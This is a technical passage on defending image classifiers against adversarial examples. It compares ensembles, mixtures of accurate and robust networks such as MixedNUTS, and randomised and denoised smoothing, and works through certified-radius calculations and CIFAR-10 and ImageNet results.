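The leaderboard allows only rough comparisons. An ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks from 2020 has 51.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a single ResNet-50 from 2019 has 49.3%. The ensemble's additional pretraining may explain some of the 2.3-point difference. By 2022, one ResNet-18 with about a sixth of the ensemble's weights had reached 52.5% without training on generated images, so better training of a single small network raised robust accuracy more than adding two members did.

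Deng and Mu's ensembles of eight ResNet-20 networks, described earlier, had at most 39.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than the 44.3% of the single ResNet-18 above. But eight ResNet-20s together have only about a fifth as many weights as the ResNet-18, so this does not settle the question either. Deng and Mu also proposed a training method, iGAT, which divides adversarial images that are hard for the whole ensemble among its members, so that each specialises in some of them. iGAT improved several existing ensembles, but this does not show that a defender should prefer an ensemble to one larger network.

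A convincing test would compare three jointly trained copies of a leading design, such as WideResNet-82-8, with a single network that uses three times the compute of one copy and is trained on the same data. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard does not include such a pair of models.

### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

A different kind of ensemble tries to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. It combines an ordinary, accurate network with an adversarially trained one:

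p(x) = (1 − α) · p_accurate(x) + α · p_robust(x)

An attacker can make the accurate network give any answer, so all the protection must come from the robust one. In the worst case, the accurate network assigns 100% probability to a wrong class. The mixture still gives the correct answer if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than (1 − α)/α.

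With α = 0.6, that margin is 0.67. Suppose the robust network gives an attacked image of a cat 80% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", while the accurate network gives 100% for "dog". The mixture gives "cat" 48% and "dog" 46%, so it classifies the image correctly. If the robust network were less confident, with 70% for "cat" and 15% for "dog", the mixture would give "cat" 42% and "dog" 49%. It would then be wrong, although the robust network alone would have been correct.

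The mixture therefore works well only if the robust network has high confidence when it is right and low confidence when it is wrong. Adversarially trained networks already tend to behave this way, even under attack. MixedNUTS strengthens this tendency by applying a non-linear function to the robust network's logits, without further training either network. Another method, adaptive smoothing, trains a small third network to choose α for each image.

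| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 alone | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| MixedNUTS (ResNet-152 and WideResNet-70-16) | 95.2% | 69.7% |
| Adaptive smoothing (the same two designs and a mixing network) | 95.2% | 68.1% |

MixedNUTS makes almost 30% fewer errors on clean images than the robust network in the first row, but is one point less robust. This result is more believable than most claims made for ensembles, because MixedNUTS is not claimed to be more robust than its robust member. Its designers' adaptive attack lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points more than AutoAttack did. The larger WideResNet-94-16 is still four points more robust but less accurate on clean images, so the choice depends on how often the defender expects to face an attack.

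### Randomised smoothing

All the figures so far are upper bounds that a better attack could lower. Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound that holds against any attack. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy with a base classifier f, and returns the most common label.

Suppose the base classifier labels a share p of all possible noisy copies "cat", and p is more than half. Then the vote stays "cat" for every perturbation with an l2 length below

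R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the distribution lies. It is 0 for p = 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%.

A linear base classifier shows where this comes from. If the image lies at a distance d from the decision boundary, a noisy copy is misclassified only when the noise moves it more than d towards the boundary. The noise in that direction is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so the share of correct copies is p = Φ(d/σ), which gives d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). The majority vote changes once the attacker has moved the image a distance d towards the boundary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the linear classifier is the worst case, so any other classifier with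 the same p, however jagged its boundary, keeps its majority vote at least as far from the original image.

The defender can't classify every possible noisy copy, so they estimate p from a sample. Suppose σ is 0.25 and 9,000 of 10,000 copies get the label "cat". With 99.9% confidence, p is at least about 0.89, and Φ⁻¹(0.89) is 1.23, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.23, or about 0.31. To certify the usual l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 with the same σ, p would have to be at least 0.977. If the vote is too close to establish a majority, the defender returns no answer.

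The sample size also limits the radius, even if every copy gets the same label:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Certified radius | Radius for σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |

A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same vote, but the added noise makes the picture harder to recognise, which lowers both p and clean accuracy. The best σ therefore depends on the radius the defender cares about.

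### A denoiser or an ensemble inside the vote

The base classifier has to classify very noisy images, which an ordinary network cannot do reliably. One solution is to train it on noisy images. Another, called denoised smoothing, puts a denoiser D in front of an ordinary classifier f and takes the vote over f(D(x + noise)). The proof applies to any function of the noisy image, so the certificate holds for the whole system, even if the denoiser is fragile or has no gradient.

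In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove random noise, which it was trained to do, and the vote provides the guarantee. This is the main difference from the purifiers that failed, because their designers relied on the denoiser to remove a perturbation.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy for an l2 radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71% by using a ready-made diffusion model for a single denoising step, followed by a ready-made classifier.

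DiffPure also adds noise first, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, so a majority vote over its runs has a certificate. If 128 runs all agree, the certified l2 radius is about 0.28. The attacks that broke DiffPure are consistent with this certificate, because a perturbation of 8/255 on every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of 1.74.

An ensemble can also serve as the base classifier. Suppose that one member's logit gap has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 over the noisy copies. The gap is positive for 84% of the copies, which gives a radius of 1.00σ. If three such members respond to the noise independently, the standard deviation of their average gap falls to 0.58. The average gap is then positive for 96% of the copies, and the radius rises to 1.73σ, the same factor of √3 that an ensemble of linear members gained under an l2 budget. If the members' gaps have a correlation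 of 0.5, the radius is only 1.22σ, and identical members give no gain.

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) made this argument and found that ensembles did certify larger radii. This benefit of diversity is measurable, and a joint attack cannot undo it because the certificate covers every attack within the radius. An ensemble of three models triples the computation, but using that computation to run a single model on more noisy copies would not have the same effect, because extra copies only improve the estimate of p, while the ensemble raises p.

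### What a certificate covers and costs

A smoothing certificate guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the smoothed classifier's label for one image will not change under any perturbation within a given radius in a given norm. The label may still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only images that are correctly classified and certified at the required radius.

The certified l2 radii are small compared with the perturbations allowed in the l-infinity tests. To cover a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the radius would have to be 1.74. Certifying that radius with σ = 0.5 would require that at most one noisy copy in about 4,000 gets a different label. On ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, an l2 perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 0.33/255, while an l-infinity budget of 4/255 allows an l2 length of up to 6.1. The certified 71% and the roughly 60% robust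 accuracy on the ImageNet leaderboard therefore apply to attacks of very different sizes.

Other methods certify l-infinity budgets directly, by calculating limits on every signal in the network that hold for all permitted images. One such network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.2% at 8/255 and 32.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. The true robust accuracy of the 73.7% network is known far less precisely. But the certified network's clean accuracy is 44.7%, so it misclassifies more images without an attack than the 73.7% network does under attack.

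Smoothing also takes a lot of computation for each image. At one millisecond per copy, 100,000 copies take 100 seconds. Kassis and colleagues measured 0.2 seconds per copy with DiffPure's 100 denoising steps, and at that rate 100,000 copies would take more than five hours. This is why using only one denoising step matters so much. A defender who needs only the label can use far fewer copies, but then has no certificate of useful size for that image.
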